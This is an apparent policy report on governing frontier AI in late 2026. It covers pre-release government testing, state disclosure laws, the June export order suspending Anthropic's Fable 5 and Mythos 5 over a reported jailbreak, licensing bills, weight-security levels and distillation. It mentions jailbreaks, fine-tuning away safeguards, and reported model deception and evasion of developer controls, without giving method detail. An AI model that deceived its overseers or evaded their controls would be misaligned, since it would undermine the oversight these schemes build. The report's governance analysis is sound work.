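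On 29 September the White House added the accord with AI companies, which Robles covered. Such an accord is more useful the more specific its wording is. Companies that promise only to "work with" the government on testing still decide which models to show and when. If they instead promised to hand over every model above a stated threshold, a stated number of days before release, officials could check whether they had done so. An agency could then make the promise enforceable by copying it into its purchasing contracts.

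### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

CAISI already tests models under separate agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Those agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release and for joint research on how to evaluate them. CAISI can tell a company what it found and suggest changes, but the agreements do not let it delay a launch.

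CAISI has only an indirect role in the June order. The three lead departments consult its parent, the Commerce Department, among other bodies, and BGR notes that the May draft did not include Commerce even in that role. The government gave the main role to agencies that know cyberattacks well, rather than to CAISI, which has the most practice in testing unreleased models. If those agencies and CAISI do not share results, developers may have to go through similar tests twice.

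Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. It grew out of a task force the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, then a large sum for a public testing body. Its work is much broader than the June order's benchmark and covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, and behaviour that could lead to loss of control. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and then published their findings.

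The British institute has continued to publish. Shortly before the August meeting at the White House, it released test results and warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models, according to 高. Outside researchers can examine and criticise published findings like these, which they cannot do with a classified score.

The British example is encouraging for countries without leading developers of their own. Most of the companies whose models the institute tests are American and have no legal duty to give it access. They cooperate at least partly because its specialists find problems the companies want to fix. A smaller country could build a similar reputation in one field, such as attacks on electricity grids or safeguards that fail in its language. It can also test any released model without special permission and refuse to buy systems whose makers will not share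 their safety results.

### Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act

A government that does not want to rely on developers' consent needs a statute requiring disclosure. The closest provision in US federal law is section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry, prioritise government orders and fund production for national defence.

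Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report by Congress's research arm, adds that the government must keep the information confidential in most cases. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but the section also allows up to a year in prison for wilful refusal, and a court can order a company to comply.

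President Biden used this power in his AI order of October 2023, which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains in full. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report four things to the Commerce Department:

- their current and planned training;
- how they protected that training from tampering;
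- who held the weights and how they guarded them;
- the results of safety tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave.

The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. These requirements covered training and security much better than the 2026 framework does, but they did not give the government direct access to the models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

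Critics argued that Biden had stretched the Act too far. They said it exists to secure supplies for national defence, which has little to do with safety tests of a commercial chatbot. They also pointed to the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Supporters replied that section 705 expressly covers studies of what American industry can do for national defence, and that the Commerce Department has long used it to survey companies. The Act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which powerful hacking models threaten.

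No court settled the question before the order was revoked. Supporters seem to have the better case for reports on training runs, clusters and the security of weights, which look like ordinary facts about a defence-related industry. Their case is weaker for regular safety reports on every large model, and weaker still for requiring companies to change a model in response. Section 705 lets the government collect information but does not let it block a release.

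### Is the Act still in force?

It is, as of 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The end date has moved several times:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Most of the Act's powers expire |
| November 2025 | Congress revives them until 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defence law extends them to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap spending law extends them to 11 December 2026 |

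Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm alert, covers the lapse. The next two rows come from the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) and its 2026 update. The Congressional Record (2026) contains the text of the latest extension, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports the signing. Section 705 is not one of the few provisions that never expire.

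The Defense Production Act is unlikely to lapse permanently. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, and Trump invoked it in October (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Still, the autumn 2025 gap lasted weeks, and a reporting duty that depends on section 705 could lapse just as a developer finishes an important model.

A bill in the House would renew the Act until September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The bill would also let the president put government orders first only during a declared emergency or disaster. This limit would leave section 705 in place, but critics could cite it as evidence that Congress wants a narrower Act.

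### What California and New York require

While the federal duty was disappearing, states wrote their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

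The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign spy service had copied its weights.

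New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Neither state requires a company to let officials test a model.

| Scheme | What the government gets | Timing | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Access to closed models with strong cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No penalty in the order |
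| CAISI agreements | Access to major models from five developers | Before and after release | No legal penalty |
| DPA reports (2023–25) | Training plans, security measures, test results | From the planning of a training run | Fine up to $10,000, prison or a court order |
| SB 53 | Risk plans, model reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | At release, quarterly and after incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
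| RAISE Act | Risk plans and incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The state laws and federal testing complement each other fairly well. The laws require companies to provide documents, and testing adds evidence that does not depend on a company's own account. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants several states to pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt as a single national standard, according to 高.

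### How these schemes fail

The shortage of testers is easy to underestimate. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, or 30 a year in total. If testing each model takes ten specialists in each of four fields for a month, the government needs 100 full-time specialists. These numbers are invented, but at this scale hiring is probably a bigger obstacle than money, because the same people can usually earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

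Time is short even with enough staff. If testers find a serious flaw on day 25 of a 30-day window, the developer has five days to fix it and nobody has time to check the fix. Developers also tend to keep adjusting a model until launch, so customers may get a different version from the one tested. A scheme should require developers to hand over the final version or declare what has changed since the test.

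Companies can also decline voluntary tests, and one that does may reach the market weeks before a rival that cooperates, so voluntary schemes tend to penalise careful companies. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by 高, thinks American companies have little freedom to refuse once the White House sees a security risk in a model. She is probably right about the largest ones. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved some of them individually. But this pressure depends on who is in office and whether they are on good terms with the company. Five Democratic senators made a related complaint before the August meeting, asking the White House to state its standards for judging models.

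The companies disagree about the remedy. Anthropic wants mandatory tests, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. Google proposes an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to check voluntary safety audits. Google's version would be easier to staff, but it would still miss any developer that chose not to take part.

Keeping the framework secret makes all these failures harder to detect. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish it, though they accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. They argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the rules while it drafts its own. Stan (2026),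 in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, similarly found that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

The government could answer most of these objections without revealing any test questions. It could publish the rules, how many models were tested, how many days were allowed for each, and how many companies declined. Auditors with security clearances could examine the rest, including whether any developer had released a model after a bad result without fixing it.

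## Deciding whether a model may be released

In the United States, when testers find that a new model could do serious harm, the developer normally decides whether the public may use it, because no federal statute requires a company to get permission first. For 18 days in June 2026, the government overruled one developer using an export law written for goods and technical secrets.

### The options

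A government can let developers decide whether to release a model and rely on lawsuits and criminal law if the model causes harm. This costs little, avoids delaying useful products and gives officials no chance to favour one company over another. It is good enough for most models, but not for one that could help someone start an epidemic. No court could undo that harm, and the developer might be unable to pay for it.

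Another approach is to allow the release on conditions. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would match the remedy to the flaw. A narrow jailbreak, which gets around some of a model's safeguards, might require only a patch and closer monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to criminals, its maker might have to limit access and keep fuller logs. If users could bypass the safeguards on a dangerous ability, temporary restrictions would apply. This approach is difficult because testers have to tell these cases apart quickly, and companies will dispute their judgement.

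Staged release gives the model to vetted users before everyone else, so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers can use it. There is good evidence that this helps. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, reports that the team behind the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs in one release after early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But repairs are slow. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97, about 6%. A head start of a few weeks may therefore protect only well-staffed organisations. Somebody also has to choose who gets early access, and those users gain an advantage over their competitors.

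Under licensing, no model above a stated threshold goes on the market until an agency approves it. Every developer faces the same rule and knows it in advance. But licensing delays releases, requires a large staff of testers, and favors companies that can afford the paperwork.

Emergency suspension withdraws a model that people are already using. A government would find it hard to manage without some power of this kind, because users often find flaws that testers missed. But suspension is the most disruptive option, since customers may have built products on the model. A government can combine several options, for example by allowing most models to be released freely, licensing the most capable, and keeping suspension for emergencies.

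### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or giving any foreign person access to them. Fable 5 was a consumer model, and Mythos 5 belonged to a line whose hacking ability had worried officials since April. "Foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they live, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's own researchers. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

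The two sides describe the security flaw very differently. According to Rasser, Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops its own models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the government's version, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort.

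Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the industry standard, nearly all new releases would stop.

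Neither side denies that someone got around a safeguard or that Fable was still on sale when the letter arrived, but they disagree about how much damage the method could do. In late July, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had checked this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later denied that the order was based on a phone call. In testimony that S&P Global (2026) reported, Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models. Officials did not publish that evaluation.

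Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, also cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In a simulated multi-step cyberattack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. This supports the view that Anthropic's models were not uniquely dangerous, but ten attempts is a very small sample, and Mythos Preview is an earlier model than the two in the order. More than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders when similar abilities existed elsewhere.

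Even if the government was right about the danger, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American user could still have exploited the flaw under the order.

The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, including American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June the department lifted the order, and Fable 5 became available to the public again.

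OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but released the model only to a small group that day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration approved the broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The staged release therefore delayed OpenAI's general sales by about two weeks, while Anthropic lost all use of both models for at least as long.

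### Did the law allow the order?

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. The department has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chip equipment. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, they usually concern particular buyers, mostly Chinese, and often come before a public rule. The letters are quick partly because, as Kessler told Congress, they do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application involves.

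In this case the department cited two provisions, and both have problems.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. That helps the government, but the controls cover technologies identified under the same section, through a process that involves several departments and a public comment period. Kessler testified that the Anthropic order had no interagency review. A court might therefore have asked when, if ever, the government had put Anthropic's models through that process.

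The second is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for worrying about those services, given what the models can reportedly do, but no precedent for turning that worry into a licence requirement for every foreign person. The government could argue that a Chinese agency can open an account through a third country, but the agency could just as easily use an American front company, which the order did not cover.

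#### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only if something is exported. When someone in Paris uses Fable, the model stays on a server and only text crosses the border. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. The opinions are still on its website, and the cloud industry relies on them.

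In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power an agency may already have.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to it. Someone chatting with Fable never sees its weights, design or source code.

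The government's best counterargument is that if rivals can train their own models on Fable's replies, a practice called distillation, access might gradually give away the technology. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If such laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

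Rozenshtein suggests another route, in which a model's answer is itself the controlled technology. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and certain cyberattack tools are controlled items. If Fable writes working attack code for a foreigner, that reply could meet the definition, and the user has clearly received it. This could support a rule against particular kinds of output. It gives much weaker support to the actual order, which covered whole models, including their answers on harmless subjects such as cooking, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build.

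The law is clearest about weights. Anyone who has them has the technology, so letting a foreign employee copy them is probably a release. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers. The company may have needed some of them to repair the flaw, and the researchers were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

#### The exception for published material

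Under section 734.7, export rules do not apply to technology or software that its owner has published. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this a plausible argument for Anthropic. It looks less promising because the company had sold access to Fable without publishing the model. Anthropic would also have had to argue that offering Fable to the public counted as publishing it, but that letting a person use it did not count as releasing it. It could have made both arguments in the alternative, but each would have weakened the other.

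#### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, which critics had earlier raised against Biden's reporting duties. Rasser describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the president's emergency tariffs.

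Legion dropped the case once it had access again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on the order. A government that withdraws an order within three weeks can usually avoid a judgment and still threaten to use the same power again.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the authority novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found it "facially plausible", but he too considered it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions it used. A court would probably have upheld a control on the weights, but it would have had good reasons to reject the ban on using the models, which went well beyond anything the department had previously treated as an export.

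### A licence in all but name

The president's June order set up voluntary testing and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department took two models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI restricted a launch at officials' request and waited for their approval to widen it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does.

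The best evidence for this comes from the government. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who ignore the route in the June order now know this. A company that hears this from the head of the export control bureau is not choosing freely. The pressure continued in early December, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

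Conner objects mainly to secrecy. Since nobody has published the standards, an administration could give one political party early access to a model and refuse it to the other, or hold back one company's product while letting a favoured rival release its own. There is no evidence that officials have done either. But people were bound to suspect a grudge in June, because the Pentagon was already in a public fight with Anthropic and the government could not point to a written standard to show that it would have treated OpenAI the same way.

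The government's defenders can reply that it has to be able to act fast, because a jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon and writing a regulation usually takes months. If the flaw had been as serious as Sacks believed, waiting for public comment would have been absurd. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Conner partly agrees, conceding that another administration might have taken the same step against Mythos and that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models.

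A government can act quickly and still explain itself. Rasser, who works at SCSP, proposes a statutory agency that would review most frontier models for 30 days before release. The agency could also respond to an urgent claim within 72 hours and issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency got the finding independently validated and put its reasons in writing within 30 days. Courts could review the result.

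Three days is too short to evaluate a model from scratch. Rasser answers that the agency would only have to check one specific claim against tests it had already run. That seems feasible for a jailbreak that someone can demonstrate, but much harder for a worry about how a model might behave in unusual circumstances. The agency would also need more people. CAISI has about 30 staff, although it has completed more than 40 evaluations.

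Under such a procedure, the June order might still have gone out within days, but it would have lapsed a month later unless someone independent had confirmed that the jailbreak did what Amazon's researchers thought it did.

### What a statute could look like

Europe has a law of this kind in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act does not require approval before release. Developers of the largest models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. If the Commission doubts that a company has done so, it can take these steps:

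1. demand documents and information;
2. evaluate the model itself, with access that can extend to its source code;
3. require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
4. fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, and the EU's Court of Justice can review it. This gives the Commission far more leverage than California has under its law, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Act's main weakness is that it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may not examine a dangerous model until Europeans are already using it.

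Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers most chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. Political content comes first on the standard's list of risks, ahead of discrimination and privacy. The system shows that a large country can register AI services before launch and still have a thriving industry. But it is poor evidence that prior approval would stop dangerous models, because its main purpose is to control what chatbots say and it does not apply to services that the public in China cannot use.

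By early December 2026, the U.S. Congress had three serious proposals before it. Hashim and colleagues find that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the only bill discussed here that would require approval before an advanced model is released. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the approval requirement would in effect put the administration's present practice into law.

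The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version scaled its duties to the developer's size and included independent audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it without a Republican co-sponsor. Her version also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for more, calling government-set, enforceable standards a minimum.

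**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get that power almost at once, but most of the other provisions would start only after 18 months. Until then, the country would be close to the June situation, with an emergency power and few standards for using it, though the power would have a much firmer legal basis.

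| Law or bill | Approval before release | Who tests | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Developers, then the Commission if it has doubts | In force |
| Chinese registration | Yes, for most public chatbots | Companies, with official checks | In force |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent organisations | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No | Independent organisations | Proposed |
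| SAFE AI Act | No, but models must meet standards | Government staff inside companies | Discussion draft |

Any American bill that does not pass by early January lapses when the current Congress ends, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next one.

It matters who tests the models. Private organisations can grow with demand, but somebody has to check that they are competent and honest. Companies also worry about their secrets, and NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected on those grounds to the audits in a June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.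 It also warns that a requirement to test before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up.

A licensing statute needs a rule for when the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through when the agency is overworked. Automatic refusal would block companies' models because the agency lacks staff, and Congress could stop AI development by cutting the agency's budget. A reasonable compromise would be to allow release to vetted users once the deadline passes and delay general release for a further fixed period.

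Lawmakers must also decide how much danger justifies blocking a release. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated and Politico obtained. The bill would allow a block only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

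Clear numbers would protect companies from arbitrary orders, and if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the June order would have failed this test easily. But testers can rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent before a model has been released. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is a fair criticism of the word "imminent". A better standard would require a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, so that a 1% chance of a pandemic could justify a delay, unlike the same chance of a minor data leak.

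A separate statute could also cover emergency suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A narrow bill like this may have a better chance of passing than a full licensing system, but on its own it would leave the government with only the most drastic remedy, a shutdown.

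A country without leading developers has less influence over releases, because a company can skip a small market. It could still join other countries in recognising one set of test results, as Rasser proposes for American allies, and refuse to admit models that fail. It should also plan for losing access to a foreign model. On a Friday evening in June, a decision in Washington cut off every foreign user of Fable 5. Hospitals and ministries that depend on an American model need a tested substitute from another supplier.

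### Weights already published

None of these laws can reach copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded. If the European Commission orders a company to withdraw an open-weight model, the company can take down only its own copy. Users can also remove the safeguards with a little extra training, so conditions requiring a model to refuse dangerous requests do not last. US export rules generally do not restrict published weights for the same practical reason, as Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

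An American licence would not bind foreign developers either. In the week of the June order, two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Krikorian calls these models comparable to Anthropic's but does not claim they had reached Mythos's level. Congress could ban American companies from hosting such models, but that would inconvenience law-abiding users much more than criminals.

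Blocking the release of a closed model delays access to its capabilities for roughly as long as open-weight developers need to catch up. If they are six months behind, a block gives defenders at most six months to prepare, and the government should use that time to fix vulnerable systems. Any check on an open-weight model has to come before its weights are published. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, where the developer can still change or withdraw it, and publish the weights after some months without serious misuse. A licensing law could require this of domestic companies, but it would delay researchers and small firms that need to run the model themselves.

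## Keeping model weights and AI chips from rivals and thieves

Blocking a model's release achieves little if a foreign intelligence service can copy the weights from the developer's servers. A rival can also come close to matching the model without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the original's answers or by getting enough chips to build one that is equally capable.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it still needs | Main defence |
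|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | An exact copy | Chips to run it | Security and counter-espionage |
| Training on answers | A partial imitation | A fairly good model of its own, and chips to train it | Checks on customers |
| Buying or renting chips | The means to build its own model | Researchers, data and time | Export controls |

When a government blocks one route to advanced AI, the others become more attractive. For example, a country that cannot get chips has more reason to steal model weights, because running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

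### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, is the usual standard for protecting weights. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. The last column below lists only the main requirements.

| Level | Attacker | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with a few days and $1,000 | Basic precautions, such as software updates and strong passwords |
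| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | The good practice of an ordinary technology company |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff, with about ten experts and $1 million | Keep few copies of the weights, let few people reach them, watch those people, and hire outsiders to attack the system |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operations, with about 100 people and $10 million | Isolate the weights much more strictly and keep them encrypted even while the model runs |
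| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operations, with about 1,000 people, years of work and $1 billion | Use fully isolated networks, specially built hardware and physical limits on outgoing data |

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights without blocking normal use, because the weights take up far more data than the text a model sends to users. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If its servers can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief using the whole connection needs almost 12 days to copy the weights out. The same connection could carry well over 100,000 words of answers a second.

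Developers rarely say which level they have reached. Anthropic gave one of the more specific accounts in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. It expected them to stop most attackers, but not states that target the company with new methods or insiders who already have extensive access. That is close to level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but this recommendation does not show which level the company has reached. As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced reaching level 5.

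Companies have a commercial reason to avoid strict security. Isolated networks and locked-down computers slow researchers down, so the first company to adopt them risks falling behind its competitors. A government can remove that disadvantage by requiring the same level of security from every company, or by paying for the security work.

### What only a government can add

Money alone would not get a company to level 5, because some of the work belongs to the state:

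- **Threat intelligence.** An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has recruited someone at a lab or found a flaw in its equipment. A company usually learns this only if the agency tells it.
- **Vetting.** Employers can check references and criminal records. Government investigators can also check names against secret files and question people about their finances and foreign contacts.
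- **Counter-espionage.** Only the state can lawfully tap a suspected spy's phone, expel a diplomat or run a double agent.

Contracts are the quickest way to attach obligations to this help. An agency buying a model could require the developer to reach level 4 by a set date and let government hackers test its security. Classified contracts can come with security clearances, but the United States normally grants clearances only to citizens, which would exclude many of the best researchers. US law also generally bars employers from rejecting permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. A contract term can therefore remove that legal obstacle.

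Statutes also impose some security duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard for that security. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models and the facilities that house them. That standard is vague, but the European Commission can fine a company that falls short of it.

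Criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years for a similar offence. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had moved confidential files on AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account over about a year. The conviction may deter other employees, but it could not undo the theft. A hacker working from abroad will probably never stand trial.

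A foreign investor can gain access legally by buying into an American company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review a purchase that gives a foreigner control of the company. It can also review some minority stakes that bring access to sensitive technology or a seat on the board. The committee can impose conditions, such as barring the investor from technical information, and the president can block the deal.

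Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company doing certain kinds of AI work. The Act also covers assets such as intellectual property, and ministers used it in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A country without leading developers can use a similar law to protect its data centres, where foreign developers often keep copies of their weights to serve local customers.

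### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which a rival can do without stealing the weights. It works especially well when the answers include worked reasoning or long sequences of agent actions, because the imitator can learn the method as well as the result.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures come from a competitor and do not show how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models.

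Trade-secret law applies poorly when a rival trains its model on the answers of another company's model, since the company sold those answers to whoever asked for them. A copyright claim is doubtful too, because US law requires a human author. The clearest claim is breach of contract, because developers' terms usually forbid using answers to build a competing model. But an American judgment is hard to enforce in China, and the account holder may be a shell company.

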